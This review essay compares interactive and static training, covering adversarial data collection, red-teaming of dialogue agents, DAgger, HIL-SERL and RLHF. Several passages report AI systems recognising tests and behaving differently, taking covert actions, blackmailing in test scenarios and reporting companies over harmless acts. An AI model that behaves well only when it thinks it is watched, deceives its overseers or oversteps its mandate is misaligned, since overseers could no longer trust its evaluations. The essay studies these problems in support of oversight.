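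Retraining seems to have helped because it made old tricks stop working. Workers in the third group wrote increasingly complex sentences and repeated each other less. Their statements also contained fewer accidental clues to the right answer. A model given the statement without the passage was right 70% of the time on their data, compared with 75% on ordinary data.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues tested their models on the same ten passages the workers had written about. On outside collections, the three kinds of training data did about equally well, so 20 rounds only removed the disadvantage of adversarial data. A developer who wants to use the method should keep using ordinary data too, retrain often, and expect most of the improvement to be in the area people searched.

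### Making a rare failure rarer

If a single failure could be catastrophic, average accuracy matters less than how hard it is to find the next failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied this with a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. At Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they trained a classifier to reject every computer-generated story continuation in which a character gets injured. A failure meant letting an injury through. Paid workers searched for failures over several rounds, and the researchers trained new versions of the classifier on those failures.

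| Average time to find a failure | Before training on failures | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without software to help the search | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With such software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 randomly drawn snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each classifier missed two or three of these injuries. A test of that size could not have shown a twofold improvement, because the difference between two misses and one could easily be luck. People who searched for failures did find a difference between the classifiers.

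At the strict settings that Ziegler and colleagues chose, the filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This did little damage, since the program could write another continuation, and readers judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. But a medical adviser that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be much less useful.

Doubling the search time is progress, but it falls far short of the goal, because a determined person with the software still needed less than half an hour to find a failure. The time also depends on who is searching, since the researchers found more blatant failures than the workers did. A long search by one group is therefore weak evidence that nobody else could find a failure quickly.

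### One rule at a time

In a conversation, people first have to agree on what counts as a failure. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, broke this question into 23 short rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind system that answers questions and quotes web pages as evidence. One rule forbids threats and another financial advice. A worker received a single rule, tried to get the model to break it in conversation, and then judged whether the model had.

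The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model that estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. They combined it with an ordinary preference reward model to train Sparrow by RLHF, then gave the improved version back to the workers. In the final tests, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations meant to make it do so.

When the researchers trained a version of the model only to produce answers that people preferred, it broke the rules more often than before. Adding conversations from the search for failures to its training reduced the violations, as did rewarding it for following the rules. Doing both worked best.

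To test whether specific rules were useful, Glaese and colleagues gave some workers one rule each and asked others to make an earlier model say anything harmful. Workers given a rule were more likely to find violations of it. Few of those given the broad instruction thought to ask for financial advice, although their instructions listed it. Judges also agreed more about specific rules. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. But the broad instruction was also useful, because it led to at least 19 conversations with harms that no rule covered.

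Training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data for these rules, partly to protect the workers from distressing conversations. This limits the method, because the failures that are most distressing for workers to look for may be among the most important.

### Questioning as an exam

Besides using questions to find new training data, a person might ask a few to decide whether to trust the machine. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test and look for the smallest set of questions that distinguishes machines that share a person's goals from those that don't.

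They define a robot with policy π′ as ε-aligned with a person whose reward function is *R* if

V\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − V<sup>π′</sup><sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) ≤ ε for every situation *s*

- V\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the highest total reward, by the person's standards, that any policy can expect from situation *s*.
- V<sup>π′</sup><sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the total that the robot's policy can expect, again by the person's standards.
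- ε is the shortfall that the person will tolerate. If it is zero, the robot is exactly aligned.

The simplest version of the exam makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the person can write down her reward function and that the robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses what is best by its own reward function. It also assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot answers questions about its values truthfully.

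Brown and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small grid of white and grey cells, but a garden works the same way. Suppose a robot has to cross a garden, and every path tile costs both robot and owner 1 point. A tile of flower bed costs the owner 5 points, and she wants to know whether the robot cares enough about her flowers. The garden offers three choices of route:

| Journey | Through the flowers | Around the flowers | The owner prefers | The robot agrees if a flower tile costs it |
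|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to shed | 2 path tiles, 1 flower tile: 7 points | 6 path tiles: 6 points | Around | More than 4 |
| Gate to pond | 2 path tiles, 1 flower tile: 7 points | 5 path tiles: 5 points | Around | More than 3 |
| Shed to pond | 1 path tile, 1 flower tile: 6 points | 9 path tiles: 9 points | Through | Less than 8 |

She can skip the question about gate and pond, because any robot that agrees about gate and shed will agree about that too. Two questions would be enough even if the garden had 50 other routes with weaker requirements. The same exam works for any robot that meets the assumptions. It also takes less work than finding the robot's exact penalty for a flower tile, because the owner only needs to know that the penalty lies between 4 and 8.

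A robot that deducts 6 points for each flower tile passes the exam and does what its owner wants everywhere in this garden, but it might not in another. If the choice were between two flower tiles and 11 path tiles, the owner would go through the flowers, because she would deduct 10 points for them and 11 for the path. The robot would walk around, because it would deduct 12 for the flowers. Passing the exam in one garden doesn't guarantee that a robot will do what its owner wants in the next, although Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two specially built environments are enough to verify a robot's policy for an infinite family of others.

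They also show that exact verification is impossible if the person can only ask what the robot would do. A robot with no preference between two routes might happen to choose the right one every time she asks. Asking it to compare the routes would reveal that it has no preference, if it answers truthfully.

Language models meet few of these conditions. Nobody can list the features of a person's reward function for conversation, and nobody has shown that a language model maximises a reward function of its own. The assumption of truthful answers is the most troublesome, because a model with bad goals could understand the test well enough to give the answers its owner hopes for.

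### Models that question other models

Human questioners are slow and expensive, and some of the work upsets them. Glaese and colleagues used a language model to write additional hostile questions for Sparrow's training. Developers have since given models a larger part in the search for failures.

In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore, such as an AI assistant discovering wrongdoing at a company. One model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates the tested model's tools, adapting its messages to the answers over many turns. Another model, the judge, scores the finished conversations, and people read the worst ones. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions against 14 models. Some models tried to report a company even when its supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as releasing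 clean water into the sea.

The supervisor now decides what to investigate and checks the results, while the auditor writes the individual questions. This helps most when she knows roughly where failures might be but would need hundreds of attempts to find one. The auditor and judge may share a blind spot with the model they examine, especially if the same company trained all three. If she reads only the conversations that the judge flagged, she won't notice what it missed, so she should read some unflagged ones as well.

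### When the model recognises the test

The main objection to questioning is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere. Asking more questions doesn't help if the model answers all of them as it would in a test.

Current models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge, so this result alone doesn't establish the objection.

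Stronger evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. In tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced the covert actions. An unknown share of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

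One reply is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. This helps, but it conflicts with the search for rare failures, which ordinary cases seldom reveal. To find them, people construct unusual situations, and these can show the learner that it is being tested.

Another reply is to look inside the model. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more in some cases. This gives a rough idea of how much the model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests, though the researchers can't be sure they suppressed all of the relevant activity and nothing else.

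Developers can also examine real use, where there is no test for the system to recognise. But random samples of real use will usually miss a rare failure, as random tests do.

Failures that people find are still real despite this objection. A model that threatens someone in a test is capable of doing so, and the developer can train on the case. The objection applies to later tests that find no failures. Those results can mislead even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Sonnet 4.5 on examples resembling the blackmail tests carried over poorly to unfamiliar situations. A developer who trains on every failure her questioners find therefore needs other tests, written by other people, that she never uses for training.

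## Does interaction teach more for the same human effort?

People who watch, correct and question a learner can improve it, but they spend time on this that could have gone into labelling more data. Few of the experiments described so far gave a rival method the same amount of human time. It is also often unclear what did the good, because interaction can help in three separate ways:

- The data come from the learner's own behaviour, so they cover the situations it actually gets into.
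- The learner or the supervisor chooses more useful examples.
- The person gives more information with each response, for instance by demonstrating a movement instead of only disapproving of one.

In the cut-off problem, only the choice of examples varies, because every method uses the same yes-or-no labels. Most experiments change two or three of these things at once. Some also let the learner practise alone, which can improve it without further human help.

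### How small mistakes add up

The theory is clearest for data from the learner's own behaviour. It starts with behaviour cloning, a simple form of static training in which an expert performs the task and the learner trains to predict her action in each recorded situation.

Suppose the task has *T* steps, and on the expert's route the learner picks a wrong action with probability *e*. Each wrong action costs at most 1. A kart that turns too late on a racetrack ends up near the edge, where the expert never drove, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. In the worst case it goes wrong at every step from then on, and the one slip costs up to *T*. Over *T* steps on the expert's route, the learner makes *eT* slips on average, so

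extra cost ≤ *eT* × *T* = *eT*²

With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 100 wrong steps, which is every step. The actual number is usually lower. If the learner is equally likely to slip at every step and never recovers from a slip, it goes wrong at about 37 steps on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

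1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the software records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action she would have taken.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that performs best.

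The benefit depends on how much damage one wrong action can do. Let *u* be the most that it can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a run that the expert controls throughout, and hand the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all *T*. Each handover adds one step at which the learner may go wrong, with probability *e*, and each wrong action adds at most *u*. After *T* handovers,

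extra cost ≤ *u* × *e* × *T*

If *u* is 1, the bound in the example drops from 100 to 1. If a wrong action is harder to repair and *u* is 20, the bound is 20. But if a wrong action sends the kart into a ravine and ends the race, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

The two bounds also define *e* differently. For copying, it is the error rate on the expert's route, while for DAgger it is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. A simple learner may make more errors in those situations, because it has to handle more kinds of them with the same few adjustable numbers.

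### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space. A human expert supplied the correct steering for each image, and the learner computed its steering from a weighted sum of the image's colours. Each lap produced about 1,000 labelled images. When the learner trained only on the expert's driving, extra laps didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15.

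Both methods received the same number and kind of labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of using data from the learner's own behaviour. The human effort was also modest. At five steering commands a second, 15 laps would take about 50 minutes to label in real time. But the expert's job is strange, because she has to indicate how she would steer while the kart goes somewhere else.

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., a planning program with full access to the game's internal state supplied the labels. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that only copied it often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger's learner eventually got stuck too, but it received labels for those situations and learned to get free. It travelled about 3,000 of roughly 4,250 units per stage.

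The third test used handwritten words, which the learner read one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. The learner got 83.6% of letters right when trained with the correct previous letter as the clue, and 85.5% when DAgger trained it with its own guesses instead. Every letter in the collection already had a label, so training on the learner's own guesses required no further human work.

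### A different loss for the copier

The *eT*² bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how low the error becomes after *n* demonstrations, and concluded that copying is much better than its reputation if the learner minimises the logarithmic loss:

loss = Σ log( 1 / π(*a*|*x*) )

Here π(*a*|*x*) is the probability the learner's policy gives the expert's action *a* in situation *x*, and the sum covers every step of every demonstration. An expert action that the learner gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. A loss that only counts wrong actions would treat these as 0 and 1. For a single demonstration, the sum measures how likely the learner is to reproduce the whole sequence of actions. Language model developers already train with this loss.

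The proof uses the fact that learner and expert face the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the learner's drift into unfamiliar situations doesn't affect the bound. If *R* is the highest total reward a run can earn, the learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most *R* times that chance. When 1% of runs contain a disagreement and a run can earn up to 100, the shortfall is at most 1. In the older analysis, the 1% applied to every step rather than to the whole run.

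For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

|Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations, *R* = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4. The number of steps matters only through *R*. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then *R* equals *T* and the cost grows in proportion to *T*, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair. They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this for every set of policies, even when the expert can easily recover from mistakes.

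Several conditions have to hold:

- The expert's policy must be among those the learner can represent.
- The learner must use the same adjustable numbers at every step, as most neural networks do. If it has a separate policy for each step, DAgger can still be better.
- The comparison counts whole demonstrations. An interactive method gets as many labelled runs as the copier, and each label costs the same.

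An expert whose actions vary needs more demonstrations, but interaction still gives no general advantage.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory using neural networks as the experts. Longer runs did not make the copier noticeably worse in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did make it worse in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

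The copiers in these tests had the same kind of network as the experts, so they met the first condition by design. Human teaching often won't meet it, because a person may notice a sound or remember something that the robot's camera never recorded. Ross and colleagues' experiments probably didn't meet it either, since the Mario planner saw the game's internal state and the learner only combined features of the image. The two results are therefore compatible, and the choice between copying and interaction depends partly on how well the learner could imitate the expert with unlimited demonstrations.

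Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which interaction matters a great deal. The expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the right response to a wrong first action is simple. A learner that only copies the expert has to learn the complicated rule, while an interactive learner can skip it and learn how to recover from a wrong first action.

### When no copy is exact

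A robot arm chooses a force or an angle rather than an action from a list. Its choice will almost never equal the expert's exactly, so learner and expert "disagree" at the first step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the favourable results for copying do not extend to this setting. In some tasks, the copier's error while acting exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an error grows by 10% per step, a deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre becomes almost 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

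This happens even in stable systems, where a small push would die out by itself. In the constructed example, the expert's data fit two different systems, each with its own expert. A response that keeps one system steady destabilises the other, and the learner can't tell from the data which one it is in. Doing nothing would be safe, but it wouldn't copy the expert. In a simulation of such a system, random movements eventually did better than every learned policy.

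The result covers any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, but it assumes that the learner's policy is simple, meaning that similar situations lead to similar actions with at most some fixed noise. It may not apply to more complex policies. One remedy is action chunking, in which the robot carries out a short sequence of movements before taking in new observations. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. An expert who deliberately strays from her usual path while recording demonstrations gives the learner some of the benefit of DAgger, without having to watch the learner act.

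Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system being controlled is unstable, like a pole balanced on a hand, learning from the expert's recordings alone cannot rule out exponential growth in error, even with a better algorithm or a more complex policy. This is the strongest theoretical argument here for interaction, though the learner could interact with the pole rather than the expert.

### The price of a label

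Foster and colleagues measure human effort in whole runs, so an interactive expert has to label every step the learner takes. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure it in single labels and reach a conclusion more favourable to interaction. In their method, the learner performs the task, the software picks one random moment from the run, and the expert labels only that moment. The learner can then use the label before its next run.

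Let *C* be the effort such a label takes relative to one recorded action in a demonstration. For the same total effort, the interactive method has the better guarantee when *C* is well below *R*/*u*. If a run is worth 100 and one mistake loses at most 5, a label could take several times as much effort as a recorded action and still be worth collecting, up to a limit of about 20 times.

Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps each. On several tasks, the interactive method matched or beat copying with half as many labels, and the gains were larger on the harder tasks. Since the software chose at random which moments to label and both methods used the same kind of label, the experiment isolates the effect of using data from the learner's own behaviour.

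However, the experts were neural networks, which can label an isolated moment as easily as any other. A person shown one moment from the middle of a long run must first work out what is happening, so *C* could be large. Li and Zhang acknowledge that when people take over from a robot, correcting a short stretch may take less effort than labelling each moment in it separately.

### Robots that practise under supervision

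Robot researchers now usually let people intervene. In Luo, Xu and colleagues' *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure, from which the system learns to recognise a completed task. The person then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practises by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever the system recognises success. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets into trouble.

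HIL-SERL stores the supervisor's corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of its training examples from this collection. Short, specific corrections worked best. When supervisors repeatedly took over for long stretches and finished the task, the system overestimated how good the robot's situation had been before they stepped in.

Luo and colleagues compared the results with behaviour cloning on the same number of demonstrations or corrections. The table gives some of their tasks:

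| Task | Training time | Success of copying | Success of HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

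Across all tasks, copying succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, while HIL-SERL always succeeded and worked 1.8 times as fast. But not all of this gain came from interaction. In the Jenga task, correcting the robot mid-whip was impractical, so it learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. Its success rate still rose from 8% to 100%, and the whole gain came from practice with an automatic reward. Luo and colleagues say that corrections were crucial for tasks the robot could hardly learn from scratch. This is plausible, since a robot that never inserts a memory card never gets a reward to learn from.

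Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses a similar mixture in *π\*0.6* (2025). The method starts with a large model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot then works on a task while experts step in by remote control. A second model estimates how well the task is going, and training uses these estimates to identify which actions turned out better or worse than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The gain comes from demonstrations, corrections and independent practice together, so it doesn't show how much an hour of correction contributes.

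*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this method to humanoid robots in shops. The robot treats every human correction as a good example, regardless of the second model's estimates. This makes sense if the supervisor knows how to recover and the estimates are unreliable, but it would also teach the robot any mistakes she makes.

A fairer test of corrections would hold the amount of practice constant. *ReF-HIL* (2026) comes closer to this because it compares four methods that all learn from human interventions, including HIL-SERL, on five tasks with a real robot arm. It measures both how often the robot succeeds and how much people have to intervene. This comparison can show which method makes better use of corrections, but not whether the corrections were worth the supervisor's time, because every method receives them.

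### How much one response can convey

A correction also contains more information than a press of TAMER's approval key. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) studies this with INQUIRE, a system that chooses both what to ask and what kind of answer to request. INQUIRE can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a preference between two attempts, or approval or disapproval. It estimates how much information it expects to gain from each possible question, and can also account for the teacher's effort.

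A teacher's choice between two options can provide at most 1 bit of information, while a demonstration that picks out one of 1,000 possible movements can provide almost 10 bits. But if the choice takes five seconds and the demonstration takes a minute, the demonstration provides at most 0.17 bits per second of the teacher's time, slightly less than the choice's maximum of 0.2.

In four simulated tasks, INQUIRE learned more accurate reward functions than two systems that used a single kind of question or a fixed sequence of kinds. The advantage was greatest when the robot had to ask again in a situation where it had already received feedback. This is good evidence that different kinds of answer are useful at different times. It is weaker evidence about people's time, because a program played the teacher and the effort assigned to each answer was an assumption.

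### Comparing old answers or new ones

With language models, the argument is mainly about when people should make their comparisons. The early evidence came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in which people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game while the learner was still training. They taught one simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

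The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. The learner did poorly, because the early clips contained little of the behaviour that it developed later. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever. A program made the comparisons in these tests from the game's true score, so differences between human judges played no part. Only the timing of the comparisons changed, so the tests isolate the effect of collecting data on the learner's own behaviour as it develops.

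The system normally collected human feedback on clips where several reward models disagreed. In a separate test, the researchers chose clips at random instead, and performance improved on some tasks. So fresh clips helped more reliably than selecting clips by disagreement, at least with this crude measure of uncertainty.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the same idea for language models at Anthropic. They retrained their models about once a week on new comparisons people had made between answers from the latest versions. The new comparisons help keep the reward model reliable as the answers change.

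They also trained models on datasets of equal size, with and without the newer comparisons, and people preferred the model that had learned from the newer ones. This supports refreshing the data, but the same number of comparisons doesn't necessarily take the same effort. Two good answers are probably harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, so the later comparisons may have taken longer.

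Direct preference optimization needs no fresh answers, so it raised the question more directly. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that training on fresh answers did better than training on a fixed file when both moved the model equally far from its starting point. Neither the range nor the quality of the answers in the file fully explained the gap. Models trained on the file were better at telling which of two answers was preferred but worse at writing good answers. This fits the weakness of the loss in the worked example, where probability moved to answers outside the file.

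The answers used for training may not have to come from the latest version of the model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared training on a fixed set of answers with methods that update the model before every new batch of answers or only occasionally. On mathematics and instruction following, frequent and occasional updates gave similar results, and both did much better than the fixed set. If human comparisons work the same way, weekly rounds would capture much of the benefit without anyone having to give feedback continuously while the model trains.

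These later experiments relied mostly on automatic judgements, from a reward model or a program that checks mathematical answers. They therefore strongly support training on data from the learner's own behaviour, but provide almost no evidence that more human involvement helps. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, used another language model instead of people to compare fresh answers from the model in training. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to one trained on a fixed dataset. The automatic judge can be wrong, so people still have to find its mistakes.

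### Counting the person's time

The number of labels is a poor measure of a supervisor's effort. Suppose she uses HIL-SERL to teach a robot to insert a memory card. Recording successes and failures takes about five minutes, and 30 demonstrations of ten seconds each take another five. Then the robot trains for an hour and a half. If she has to watch throughout, she spends nine tenths of her time watching and correcting the robot.

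In those 90 minutes she could have recorded about 270 more demonstrations, allowing ten seconds for each and ten seconds to reset the card. Luo and colleagues matched the two methods on the number of demonstrations or corrections, not on hours. Copying might still have done worse with the extra demonstrations, since more laps by the expert did not help the kart. But the success rates alone don't show that interaction saved human time. The calculation would also change if she could supervise several robots at once, which may become possible as each one improves and needs fewer interventions.

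Studies of image labelling come closer to measuring time. The most direct comparison reviewed in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* used RootPainter, a program that learns to outline objects such as roots while a person corrects its predictions. Two people labelled three sets of images, spending equal time on correcting the program and on labelling images in full. Measurements by the resulting models matched the true values with an *R*² of 0.80 after corrections and 0.75 after full labelling (1 is perfect agreement). The difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to show that either method was better or that the two were equally good.

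Other studies in the review report large savings with important qualifications:

| System | Saving | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RootPainter3D | A physician outlined each of the last ten hearts in 122 seconds, against 421 by hand | The physician had already processed more than 900 hearts while the model trained |
| Cellpose 2.0 | One person drew 167 cells instead of 663 for one type of image, and 158 instead of 897 for another | The time needed to inspect the other cells |
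| XpertLoop | Correcting the model's outlines took up to 90.3% less time for kidneys and 48.2% less for tumours | The work that went into training the model |

The physician does save effort in the later sessions, which matters to a hospital with thousands more scans to process. For a developer who needs only 50, the early sessions might take more extra effort than the later ones save. A comparison should therefore state how long people will use the trained system and include the sessions in which it still performed badly.

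Inspection also takes time even when the person changes nothing. In a study by Benenson and colleagues that the review discusses, people took about four seconds to decide that an outline needed no correction. Later rounds took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. Counting clicks would miss both the time spent on outlines that needed no correction and the slowdown in later rounds.

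Simulated users make interaction seem to take less effort than it does. Programs that imitate a user often click in the middle of the largest error, while real people click in less convenient places. When the RClicks project based its simulation on 475,544 real clicks, the systems needed roughly 5% to 29% more clicks to reach the same quality. This correction is modest, but it is a reason for caution about results like Callaghan's, where the simulated teacher has no trouble understanding the question.

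Faster responses from the machine don't always save time either. Crayons was designed to retrain within seconds, at some loss of accuracy. The review describes a test in which ten people taught it to recognise skin using two different algorithms. They needed between three and four minutes on average with the algorithm that trained more slowly but generalised better, and more than ten with the faster one. Each round took longer with the slower algorithm, but people apparently needed fewer rounds.

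Interaction is most worth a person's time when the learner's own actions lead it into situations that nobody would have recorded, when the person can quickly see what went wrong, and when the learner can recover. The kart and memory-card examples meet these conditions. Much less human effort is needed when the learner can practise against a reliable automatic score, as the Jenga robot showed, or when the answers already exist, as with the handwritten words. For language models, occasional rounds of fresh comparisons look like a better use of human hours than constant supervision. The supervisor's attention is then most useful on the cases that the automatic judge gets wrong.

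## Why most machine learning research has kept to fixed datasets

Most researchers don't use interactive training, even though it can be worth a person's time. Nobody seems to have surveyed them about why, so most of the evidence is researchers' own accounts of the obstacles they met. Many of these accounts come from people who develop interactive methods and want others to adopt them.

The survey closest to this question is about active learning. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on natural language processing (AI that deals with text) in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those who had not used active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected setup to take too much work, 32% had no suitable labelling tool or didn't know of one, and 25% had never heard of the method. Only 14% doubted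 that it works.

Inconvenience therefore seems to deter people more than doubts that active learning works. Respondents probably favored active learning more than the field as a whole does, since the researchers personally invited 601 people who had written papers about it. The obstacles are presumably larger for interactive training, which needs more of a person's attention and more complex software.

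In a similar survey in 2009, only 20% of respondents had used active learning to support labelling, and the main complaints were much the same. The wait while the model retrains between batches of labels has since become less of a concern, and more than half of the recent respondents would accept a wait of a day. That is acceptable for active learning, but a supervisor who has to wait a day to see the effect of a correction is not doing interactive training as Amershi and colleagues describe it.

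Habit is also part of the reason. *We're Still in the Batch Mode Era of Machine Learning* (Simon, 2023) compares training a model to computing with punch cards, when a programmer handed over a stack of cards and collected the results the next day. Simon, a software engineer, thinks that engineers naturally write programs that work out of sight and then return a result, unless they set out to build something interactive. This explains how the habit began, though there are better reasons why it lasted.

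### One file can train many models

The label on a photograph of a cat stays correct when somebody invents a better classifier, so the label can be reused. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains why feedback on a model's own behaviour is harder to reuse. If a system can give a huge number of answers, a judgement may concern an answer that no other model would give. If the system acts in a complicated environment, each version of it encounters different situations and needs data about them.

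Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. Developers can reuse a file of questions with human answers, but training on it gives no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. It also teaches the system to answer as a person would, even when a different approach would work better. For instance, the system won't learn to respond that it lacks some common-sense fact, because the people who wrote the answers knew it. Scoring the system's own answers avoids these problems, but those answers change as it learns, so somebody has to keep scoring them.

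Suppose a team wants to compare ten variants of a model, and each variant needs 20,000 judgements. The team needs 200,000 judgements if people judge each variant's own answers, but only 20,000 if all ten variants share one file of judgements. At a minute per judgement, that is about 3,300 hours of work against 330. Another team can then download the file and train an eleventh variant without collecting any new judgements.

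The tenfold difference is a worst case, because old judgements don't become false. People who preferred one answer to another last month probably still do, though the judgement is less relevant to what the model now writes. Variants of the same model also give similar answers at first, so the team could collect 2,000 judgements on each variant and pool them. The Arbital essay notes that people may want to mark more strictly as a system improves, which would mean adjusting old scores, whereas a model of comparisons can stay in use.

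Pooling is less helpful for research than for building a product. If answers from one training method are also used to train a system with another, the experiment no longer shows how well the second method works alone. A researcher who wants a clean comparison may have to pay for all 200,000 judgements.

Active learning has a related problem, even though its labels stay correct. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, point out that labelled data often outlast the model that chose them. They tested what happens when a different model inherits the data, using existing datasets with the labels hidden until a model requested them. The models were a support vector machine (SVM) and two kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM. The table gives their accuracy at sorting customer reviews into positive and negative after training on a fifth of the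 available reviews:

| Model trained on the data | Random reviews | Chosen by the SVM | Chosen by the CNN | Chosen by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 73.6% | 74.2% | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| CNN | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.8% | 71.5% |
| LSTM | 68.0% | 66.6% | 66.5% | 66.3% |

The CNN did best when trained on reviews it had selected itself and worst on those the LSTM had selected. The LSTM did better with random reviews than with its own selections. Across four collections of texts, a model's own selections beat random data in 60.9% of the reported cases, while another model's selections did so in only 37.5%. Active learning worked better for finding names of people and places in text, where it consistently helped even when the selected data was used to train a different model.

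In experiments on sorting texts, at least one selection rule beat random choice in 75% of the combinations of model, text collection and amount of training data, but a developer has to pick the rule in advance. Checking whether it was the right one takes a large random sample, which active learning is meant to avoid. All three models in these experiments predate today's language models, but some of Romberg and colleagues' respondents still listed a dataset's dependence on its model as one reason active learning had helped them less than it might have.

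### Comparing methods when teachers differ

A benchmark is a standard task with a set way of scoring and often set training data. If two teams train on the same data and one gets a higher score, the difference is probably due to its method. If the systems learn from human teachers instead, the difference may be due to the teachers. Recording one system's lessons and replaying them to another doesn't solve this, because the teacher was correcting the first system's mistakes.

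Medical researchers face the same difficulty with patients, and they deal with it by assigning people to treatments at random. Interactive training can use this method too, but it takes a lot of teachers. Suppose the accuracy that learners reach varies between teachers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and one method is really 5 points better than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs

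*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)² ≈ 63 teachers

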